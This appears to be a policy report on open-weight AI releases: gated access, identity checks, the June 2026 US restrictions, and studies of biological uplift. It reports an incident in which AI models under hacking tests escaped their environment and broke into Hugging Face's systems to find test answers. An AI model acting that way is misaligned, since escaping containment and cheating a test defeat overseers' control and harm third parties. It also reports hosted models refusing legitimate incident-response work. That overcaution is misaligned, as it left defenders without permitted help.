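People who favour publication want governments to count the benefits of open weights as well as the risks. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people in the United States, and if open models helped to cure several cancers sooner, that could outweigh even a hundred such attacks. The comparison is fair for attacks of that size, but it doesn't cover a pandemic that kills millions. It also holds only if researchers need the weights to find the cures, and a hosted model might do just as well.

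Most of the drawbacks of restricting weights are difficult to measure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observes that the effects of open models are often ambiguous, so people tend to stress whichever benefits or risks they already care about. The drawbacks also depend heavily on how many models a government restricts. A rule that covered only the few strongest models would not affect most current uses.

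Access to the weights of Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, let researchers cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten, according to a comment that the Center for Democracy and Technology sent to NTIA. Other commenters said that restrictions would slow work on bias, security and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open models with enabling breakthrough research, although it argues for tiered release. These broader claims are plausible, but they don't show how much research depends on the largest models. Mistral 7B has 7 billion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion, and no threshold near the frontier would have affected it.

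On competition, the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88 per cent of the AI that American businesses use in their products and operations through an API. The article's author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July letter. The figure shows that the market is concentrated even though open-weight models are already available, but it doesn't show how much more concentrated the market would be without them.

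The evidence on prices is more direct. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, according to *Model Panic* by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models. The performance gap depends on the test, however. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 51, and by late July the strongest closed model scored about 60, according to figures in ComplexDiscovery.

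If GLM-5.2 can handle its tasks, a business that spends $1 million a year on a leading American model could still save about $800,000 by switching, based on R Street's ratio. It would lose that saving if a government banned GLM-5.2 and no other supplier matched the price, but not if the government restricted only stronger models.

The loss of privacy from using hosted models is easier to document than to measure. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes how a federal judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with names removed, to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. OpenAI had the conversations because they were on its servers. When a company runs a model on its own machines, no provider holds a record of its queries. A court could still order the company to hand over its own logs, but the company would know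 about the order and could contest it.

Many users could keep this protection even if governments withheld the largest models. More than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 will run models of about 120 billion parameters without an internet connection, according to the Atlantic Council. Their owners would lose out only if their work needed a model as capable as K3, which is far too large to run on a laptop.

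### National independence

For governments outside the United States and China, the main attraction of open weights is that no foreign supplier can switch them off. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, for the first time. Although it later reversed the decision, other developers used the episode in their marketing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later. Japan's Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls.

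The American controls gave foreign customers a reason to prefer GLM-5.2, but they didn't lead Z.ai to develop the model, which it must have trained well before the decision. The episode is good evidence that governments can cut off hosted models suddenly, though it doesn't show how much harm a longer interruption would have done.

A country can keep a downloaded foreign model for ever, but it may still rely on the same foreign companies for updates, hardware and the next version. Rio built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, and since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have consistently come from Chinese companies. Another Lawfare article compares these models to the subsidised telecom equipment that China supplied to poorer countries. It took Ethiopia years, and a second, competing Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its network.

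That dependence became more obvious on 16 October 2026, when China proposed new export controls on AI. The draft would restrict exports of core technology, including weights, for some of the most advanced models. A model meets one of the tests if it was trained on "important data" and has at least 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* gives K3 as an example of a model that large. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source projects could get automatic licences. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering affected technology immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

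That month, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discussed the consequences for other countries. It describes the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. An earlier CNAS article, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), cited a July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was a ban on publishing them.

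If China stops publishing its strongest models, an American restriction would become more effective, but also a greater burden on everyone else, because fewer substitutes would be available. Countries that have already downloaded K3 can keep using it whatever China or the United States decides. The fact that published weights can't be recalled worries people who would withhold them, but it is useful to a government that fears being cut off.

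### Hugging Face's defence against the July attack

The clearest example of open weights helping a defender comes from an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its closed models, with their refusals reduced. The models escaped from the company's test environment through an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

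Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 actions and work out what the intruders had done. It began with hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the models refused much of this work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI let the company finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, on the company's systems. SC Media quotes Hugging Face advising other defenders to choose and check, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

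Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and signed the July letter, so it had reasons to tell this story. But it named the model and the kind of requests that the hosted models blocked, which makes its account much stronger evidence than a developer's claim from the same month that K3 had fixed 15 security bugs after American models refused to help. White House adviser David Sacks repeated that claim, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it came from one user, not a recognised test.

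The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defenders when time is short, but not that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. The compliance that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face would also make it useful to a criminal. According to CNAS (2026), a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to assist with hacking and fraud, such as taking over webcams or running romance scams. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

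Anthropic could have avoided the refusals by verifying Hugging Face's identity and relaxing its safeguards for that account. Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to an outside company during an attack. To keep the data in-house, it needed the weights on its own servers, but the weights didn't have to be public.

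## The case for releasing weights only to approved users

Supporters of approved access think it can give defenders such as Hugging Face powerful weights without releasing them to everyone. They would give the weights of the most powerful models to people who have a good use for them and can keep them secure, offer others a hosted version, and let anyone download weaker models. *Beyond the Binary*, from a Brussels think tank, would let developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe.

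In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divide any decision about access into three choices: which parts of a model to share, such as its weights or its outputs; what people may do with them, such as query, inspect or fine-tune the model; and who may do so, whether the developer's own staff, auditors, researchers or the public. Publishing the weights settles all three, because anyone can then do anything with them. Under other arrangements, a developer can give different groups different kinds of access. For example, a university could download the weights while a business fine-tunes the same model on the developer's servers and the public uses it through an app.

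The case for releasing weights only to approved users rests on how much users differ in what they can do with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of user. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The fourth kind, well-resourced groups, have data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Publishing the weights makes them available to all four at once. It also gives less skilled users access to the work of more skilled ones, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to run.

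### How a gated download works

On Hugging Face, a developer can keep a model's page public but restrict access to its files. The process has six steps.

1. Request. The applicant logs in to a Hugging Face account and opens the model's page, which displays a request form.
2. Terms. The applicant accepts the developer's conditions and agrees to share a username and email address with the developer.
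3. Identity details. The developer can add its own questions, such as the applicant's full name, employer, country and intended use.
4. Decision. With automatic approval, the files become available as soon as the applicant submits the form. With manual approval, someone who works for the developer reads each request and accepts or rejects it.
5. Access token. An approved person can download the files in a browser. A program that downloads them needs an access token, a string of characters that tells the platform which account it is acting for.
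6. Log. The developer keeps a list of applicants, their answers and the decisions. It can withdraw an approval later, which blocks further downloads from that account but doesn't affect files the person already has.

None of these steps proves that the applicant told the truth. Someone can open a new email account, give another person's name and claim to work at a university, so automatic approval stops only people who won't fill in a form.

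The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 illustrates the benefits of gating downloads. ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre led the project, which published versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the gate records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the team send updates to people who deploy the model. The team can't repair copies on other people's machines, but it can tell their owners about a flaw. The gate isn't meant to stop the weights from spreading, since their Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone who downloads them to post an ungated copy elsewhere.

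The team doesn't depend on the gate for safety either. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability. Before release, the team made versions with the refusals removed, tested how much they helped with weapons and other serious harms, and let outside evaluators do the same. A single risk that was both likely and severe could have blocked the release. Recording consent is a reasonable precaution for a model that passes such a test, but a model that failed would need a gate that checks who people are.

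### What an identity check can establish

Know-your-customer checks, familiar from banking, differ greatly in what they prove.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed email address | The applicant can read messages sent there | Who the applicant is |
| Identity document matched to a photograph | Name, date of birth and usually nationality | Employer and purpose |
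| Confirmation from a university or company | An institution knows the applicant | Whether it knows about the project |
| Expert review of a project proposal | The stated use makes sense | Whether the applicant will keep to it |

The hardest gap to close is that applicants can lie about their purpose. A person who wants to make a weapon can describe a plausible vaccine project, and an expert may be unable to tell the difference. Identity checks still have some value here because applicants must give their real names, so investigators would know where to start. These checks work best against people who need to stay anonymous.

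Tse and colleagues point out that a developer no longer stands between the model and its users once it has distributed the weights. They argue that identity checks and monitoring then become the job of distribution platforms and companies that run the model for customers. This would require Hugging Face, for example, to do much more than host a form.

### Who would qualify, who would decide and what would end access

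*Beyond the Binary* would keep most models open. For frontier models that exceed a defined danger threshold but have clear scientific value, it proposes verified access, which would let only "credentialed researchers" download them. National AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, and developers would run the access programmes. The paper doesn't define a credential or give a rule for ending access, but it cites two databases of genetic and health data as examples, UK Biobank and the American dbGaP.

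dbGaP's usual procedure fills in some of the missing detail. A researcher describes the intended use and an official at the researcher's institution co-signs the application. A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then decides whether the use is permissible. Approval normally lasts a year, after which the researcher must renew it or close the project and destroy the data.

An AI developer could copy these rules, but it would have less power to enforce them. A university that mishandles NIH data risks its relationship with a major funder, whereas one that mishandles a company's weights might lose only its access to the next model. A developer also cannot easily confirm that a recipient has deleted every copy.

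Sandboxes avoid that difficulty. A researcher works with the model in an environment that an operator controls, without receiving the weights, and the operator can end access by closing the account. *Beyond the Binary* suggests sandboxes for wider, lower-risk experiments and downloads for the few people who need them. Tse and colleagues note that parts of interpretability and alignment research require direct access to a model's parameters. A sandbox could run approved code on the weights and return the results, but the researcher would depend on the operator to allow each new method.

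The framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts models into three zones.

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model for harm. The developer publishes the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give vetted researchers and auditors access, approve particular uses, or offer a hosted version while it considers publishing the weights.
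- Red: the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer suspends or postpones release.

Developers would place their own models in these zones, although the framework calls for third-party audits of any open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones. It doesn't specify what makes a researcher "vetted" or what would lead someone to lose access, so two developers could follow it and approve very different people.

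The main example is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.ai's own account, in a framework that its staff helped to write, and it doesn't cover whether the partners found anything that changed the release.

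Staged release of this kind ends with everyone having the weights, so it delays access but doesn't control it permanently. The delay helps most against cyberattacks, because partners can repair security flaws before attackers get the model. The early stages can also expose ordinary faults in the model. About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried out the Apertus 1.5 weights a month before release, and Xu and colleagues report that these testers found problems the team's own tests had missed.

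### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to control who could use two companies' strongest models. These were hosted models, whose users should be easier to screen than people downloading weights because every user already has an account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that tells agencies to design a process for vetting models before release, but bars compulsory licensing |
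| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected partners; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 8 July | Axios reports the end of the restrictions on GPT-5.6 |

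According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

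The government hadn't ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company said it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". It didn't explain why it couldn't block only foreigners. An AFP report in Dawn attributes the decision to the complexity of screening users. That is plausible, because an email address and a payment card don't reveal nationality. A French citizen living in Chicago, for example, may pay with an American card. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

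Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose, for illustration, that it had 200 million users and that software could check 99 per cent of their identity documents. If staff spent five minutes checking each of the remaining 2 million, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or a year for 83 people. A large company could afford that, but it couldn't finish the work in an evening. The June order therefore tested screening without preparation, and a company with several months' notice might have managed it.

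OpenAI had an easier task because GPT-5.6 was new and had no users to remove. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of three models, of which Sol was the strongest. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the 20 or so companies that took part, and that OpenAI hadn't expected such tight limits.

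OpenAI and the White House described the arrangement differently. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part, according to MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. But when the restrictions ended, a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. Both accounts could be technically correct, because OpenAI may have had no legal duty to wait for approval but had just seen the government force a competitor's two best models off the market.

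The disagreement matters to anyone left off the list, because a rejected company has no decision to appeal if the government maintains that it approves nobody. Such a company also couldn't find out how to qualify. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) could not identify any eligibility criteria, and according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI didn't reveal which organisations, or what kinds, had been given access. Fortune (2026) noted that the vetting process Trump had ordered on 2 June didn't exist yet. OpenAI had also judged Sol to be below the "Critical" cyber level in its own safety framework, so officials were restricting a model that OpenAI could have released under its own published threshold.

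Limiting access to short lists of organisations did at least prove workable. OpenAI had 20 partners, and roughly 100 companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks after the shutdown, following a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Fortune, 2026). But officials can approve well-known companies largely on reputation. Deciding whether to trust an unknown biologist in another country is much harder, and nobody attempted it in June.

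The department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after the company agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) noted that it remained unclear whether Anthropic had done anything to keep foreign nationals out. The company said Fable 5 would be available worldwide again on 1 July, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic could carry out the order and later restore access only because it had kept the weights.

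### Delay and staff

*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that access programmes need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, but gives no figures. As a rough estimate, if 10,000 people apply for a model in its first year and a reviewer spends an hour checking each applicant's identity, institution and project, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about five full-time reviewers. Any company that can train a frontier model can afford five salaries, but a university project might struggle.

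Delays would be a bigger problem than reviewers' wages. If half of those people apply in the first month, five reviewers would need six months to review them. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on general tasks, so they might already match the model by the time the last applicants receive it. A developer could hire temporary staff or spend less time on each case, but an hour per case is already little time to judge whether a stranger can be trusted with something dangerous.

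Supporters can partly answer this objection by requiring approval for only a very small number of models. Developers could also recognise each other's approvals, so that a laboratory would apply once rather than for every release. Approval before an emergency would help defenders such as Hugging Face, which couldn't have waited weeks for a reviewer while investigating an intrusion. These measures reduce the burden on established institutions far more than on everyone else.

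### Exclusion

Requiring credentials excludes people without institutional backing, however skilled they are. Nationality is an even cruder filter. The June order locked out foreign Anthropic employees whom the company had trusted to work on its products.

Kembery and colleagues give the example of people who fine-tune models to work better in languages with little training data. If a developer withholds the ability to fine-tune, speakers of those languages lose more than English speakers do. Kembery and colleagues also warn that tight access could delay safety research now, while models are still safe enough to study and the results could help with more dangerous ones.

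Institutions could sponsor independent researchers, and sandboxes could admit people who wouldn't be trusted to download the weights. People without approval could also still use weaker open models. Access to Apertus, for example, requires only the user's consent, and its first version was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. These options are reasonable for someone who needs a good model, but less so for someone who needs to examine the strongest one.

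Even approved researchers would be less able to share their work. When weights are public, a scientist can publish an altered version of a model for anyone to check or build on. When access is restricted, the scientist can publish the findings but not the altered weights, because those would give the public what the restriction was meant to withhold. Anyone who wants to repeat the work then has to apply for access too.

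### The power of the approver

Whoever approves users decides which companies get the best tools and which critics can look for faults. A developer has a reason to refuse a competitor or a researcher who has embarrassed it. A government could favour its allies or use access as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute. Kembery and colleagues list the abuse of regulatory power as one risk of centralising these decisions.

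They propose that companies publish their criteria for widening access, narrowing it and refusing to release a model. They also want governments to consider how to help people who lose access they depended on. Anthropic made a similar demand of the government in June. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear, fair rules based on technical facts. Independent reviewers, such as those Toh and Jain propose for their tiers, would remove the developer's conflict of interest. Deadlines and a right of appeal would make it harder for any approver to refuse people by never answering.

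A dishonest applicant can use published criteria to work out what to write. Approvers can keep some of their checks secret, but each secret check makes it harder for honest applicants to challenge a refusal.

Users can also respond to restricted access by switching to other models. The founder of a music start-up said that losing access to Fable had made him see open models as an alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January 2026 to 33 per cent in June, according to Dawn. The restrictions can't explain most of that fall, since they began on 12 June and customers were already complaining about the price of closed models.

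Restricting weights to approved users does little good once someone else openly publishes an equally capable model, but Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects governments to limit such releases. He told AFP that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China won't want them to be open either. The export controls China drafted in October are consistent with his prediction, but they would restrict who abroad can obtain a model without necessarily checking how anyone plans to use it.

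## How much a downloaded model adds to web search

Approval schemes and other limits on weights slow researchers down and shut some people out. They are justified only if a downloaded model gives a dangerous person much more help than the tools everyone already has. Researchers have studied this mostly for biological weapons. Because they can't let anyone make a real weapon, they test people and models on substitutes: exam questions, design tasks on a computer, written plans, and laboratory work with harmless materials. Models help a great deal with some of these and hardly at all with others.

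### The 2023 experiment on Llama 2

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, describe one of the first experiments on a model with its refusals removed. The biosecurity group SecureBio recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists who wanted to obtain a particular virus. They had one to three hours to question two versions of Llama 2, Meta's standard version and one that an outside developer had fine-tuned to answer anything. SecureBio spent about $20 training the second version further on virology papers, but this did not make it more accurate. Participants could also search the web to follow up what the models told them.

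The standard version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer them. No participant learned enough to obtain the virus, though one came very close, and several learned that someone with the right laboratory skills could obtain it. Participants lost much of their time to the altered model's false facts and invented references. SecureBio's own experts, who could recognise these mistakes, got all the key information from it in less than an hour.

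No participants used web search alone, so the experiment showed the effect of removing a model's refusals but not whether either version was more useful than a search engine. The comparison between the two versions also favoured the altered one, because participants had to state their harmful purpose, which a real attacker would hide. Gopal and colleagues chose this rule to imitate a future model with safeguards that nobody could trick. The standard Llama 2 did not have such safeguards, since one participant got past its refusals by claiming a legitimate purpose.

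Critics objected that the information was already public. Gopal and colleagues had already written in the paper that they were not claiming otherwise. They argued that a model saves people the work of finding, reading and combining many sources, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy.

One of the authors later conceded in an online discussion that a search-only group would have made the experiment much more rigorous. The team had considered adding one and decided against it. Without it, the author wrote, the results didn't show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the author expected more capable open models to raise that risk by acting as cheap expert tutors, and suggested that anyone who doubted this ask whether they also expected language models to contribute nothing to drug research.

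Critics of the tutor argument replied that most questions a student would ask a tutor sound innocent, so a hosted model would answer them too, and withholding weights would deny an attacker very little. This objection is stronger than the one about public information because it holds even if models help. It depends on how well people can disguise their questions.

In 2024, RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had both a language model and internet access with people who had internet access alone. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Its teams used public versions of models from summer 2023, which refused some requests. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of them a version of GPT-4 that refused less. Those with the model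 scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies involved only written work and used models that are now several generations old.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to have internet access alone and 77 to have internet access plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

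Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. They then got a goal for each task but no method, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The five tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

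The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it, compared with five of the 76 without. The results for each task come from the researchers' plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
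| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The models' clearest benefit was in growing cells. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. This is reasonable evidence of a real benefit, though when researchers test several tasks, one may look significant by chance.

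Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, but too few people finished for the main result to show whether that progress led more people to finish.

### Why the result leaves a wide range open

Before the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. Only nine people did, about 6 per cent of all participants. With so few successes, one or two people can change the result. The model group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the internet group, but if two more of its members had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2 and the models would have appeared to help.

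The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only 36 per cent of the time, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models had no effect.

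To get a more precise answer, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that models help at all is about 85 per cent. This analysis uses much more of the data, because many people succeeded at single tasks. But it deserves less weight than a planned analysis, because the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had finished. It also describes success at a single typical task. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

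These figures make a tenfold improvement very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. They don't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal because even a very small added chance of a pandemic means many expected deaths, as Greenblatt's estimate showed.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A novice working alone would probably do worse than either group, and it is unknown whether a model would help that person more or less than it did in the trial.

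### Bad hands or bad advice

Novices may have failed because they lacked the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests they needed to watch someone do the work. Over the eight weeks, participants who had models became somewhat less confident in them, while those who did not became more convinced that models would have helped.

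But Hong and colleagues also report that the models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which may explain why assembling DNA was the one task where the group with models did worse. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio and RAND later analysed transcripts of the participants' conversations and also found frequent incorrect advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier, according to a notice in Homeland Security News Wire.

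Newer, better models would give fewer wrong answers, which would help novices held back by bad advice more than those held back by clumsy technique. Growing cells, the task experts expected to depend most on tacit knowledge, was easier than they had predicted, even for people without models. That makes it harder to rely on tacit knowledge as a lasting protection.

Laboratory robots could weaken the protection further. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on a set of computer-based biology tasks for AI agents, describes how an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which assembled DNA. The robot did the work that would otherwise require manual skill. This was one procedure in a professional laboratory, and most novices don't own such a robot.

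The models in Hong's trial ran on their providers' servers, but the providers had switched off the separate safety filters, so participants had something close to what a person gets from a download. Given how far open-weight models then trailed closed ones, people could probably download models of similar general ability by the first half of 2026. Kimi K3 appeared more than a year after the trial began, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a model of its generation.

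### What newer models know

The newer open-weight models easily beat human experts on written tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model in November, compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models on four SecureBio tests.

| Subject of the test | Experts' reference score | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
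| General molecular biology | 33% | 59% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 48% | 48% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21% | 51% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the experts' reference score on the pathogen test. The experts scored low because the tests are strict. In three of the four, a person must choose every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit. A virologist who scores 21 per cent can still grow a virus, so a model's score of 56 per cent shows only that it can answer questions about the process.

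People using a model don't always perform as well as the model does alone. Hindustan Times reported that on an earlier version of the virology test, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with models 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61 per cent. The novices may have used somewhat older models, which would explain part of the gap between their scores and those of the models alone. The rest of the gap suggests that people ask the wrong questions or fail to recognise a good answer.

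Even so, models help novices considerably with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and just over 17 per cent with models, or about three and a half times as high. People often misquote the result as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

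The benefit varied with the task. On one DNA design exercise, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. On a long written exercise in virology, the internet-only group scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan with search and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tools each participant had used.

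In biology, the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 per cent of the plans they assessed, but the plans were not materially better than those written with search alone. To count as materially better, a score had to rise by at least a tenth of its scale, and by more than chance could explain, both for people starting from nothing and for people revising a plan. A model that greatly helped beginners but couldn't improve a finished plan would therefore fail the test.

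The model did exceed the threshold for radiological weapons. Amazon then did more safety training and strengthened the content filter, and the effect was below the threshold when Amazon repeated the study. Neither measure would constrain someone who had downloaded the weights.

### Help for people who already know some biology

Most of these studies recruited novices because a tool that made them dangerous could create millions of potential attackers. But novices need help with nearly everything, so they may be the last group that a model could make capable of an attack. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because someone with a biology degree can ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Experts in a related field can use a model to work in an unfamiliar one, while experts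 already in that field mainly gain speed and help with failed experiments.

OpenAI's 2024 results fit this pattern weakly. With the model, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Later models helped experts more. In Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published account of the model's tests), biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone on a planning exercise about catastrophic biological scenarios. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully viable. The result shows how much a model of this strength can help trained people, but it is only indirect evidence about downloadable models because Anthropic tested its own hosted model.

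No public laboratory trial appears to have tested models with people who already have biological training. This gap is serious because modest help might be enough for them. Gopal and colleagues cited an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already had the laboratory skills to assemble one kind of virus. Some of those researchers surely have little need for a model. People just below that skill level matter most for policy, and nobody has measured how many of them could reach it with a model's help.

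### What people would use instead

Most of these studies compare a model with web search, but a person without the weights has other alternatives.

| Alternative | What downloaded weights could add | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search without AI answers | Direct answers and help with tasks | Hong's laboratory trial, Amazon's study and the computer-based study |
| Search with built-in AI answers | Long exchanges, work with files and tools, and no refusals | No trial described here |
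| Textbooks and courses | Speed, privacy and answers about a particular problem | No trial described here |
| A hosted model that refuses some requests | Answers to those requests, with no provider to close the account | SecureBio's 2023 experiment, for openly malicious requests only |
| An earlier open-weight model | Only the improvement since that model | Reflection's trial with 20 people |

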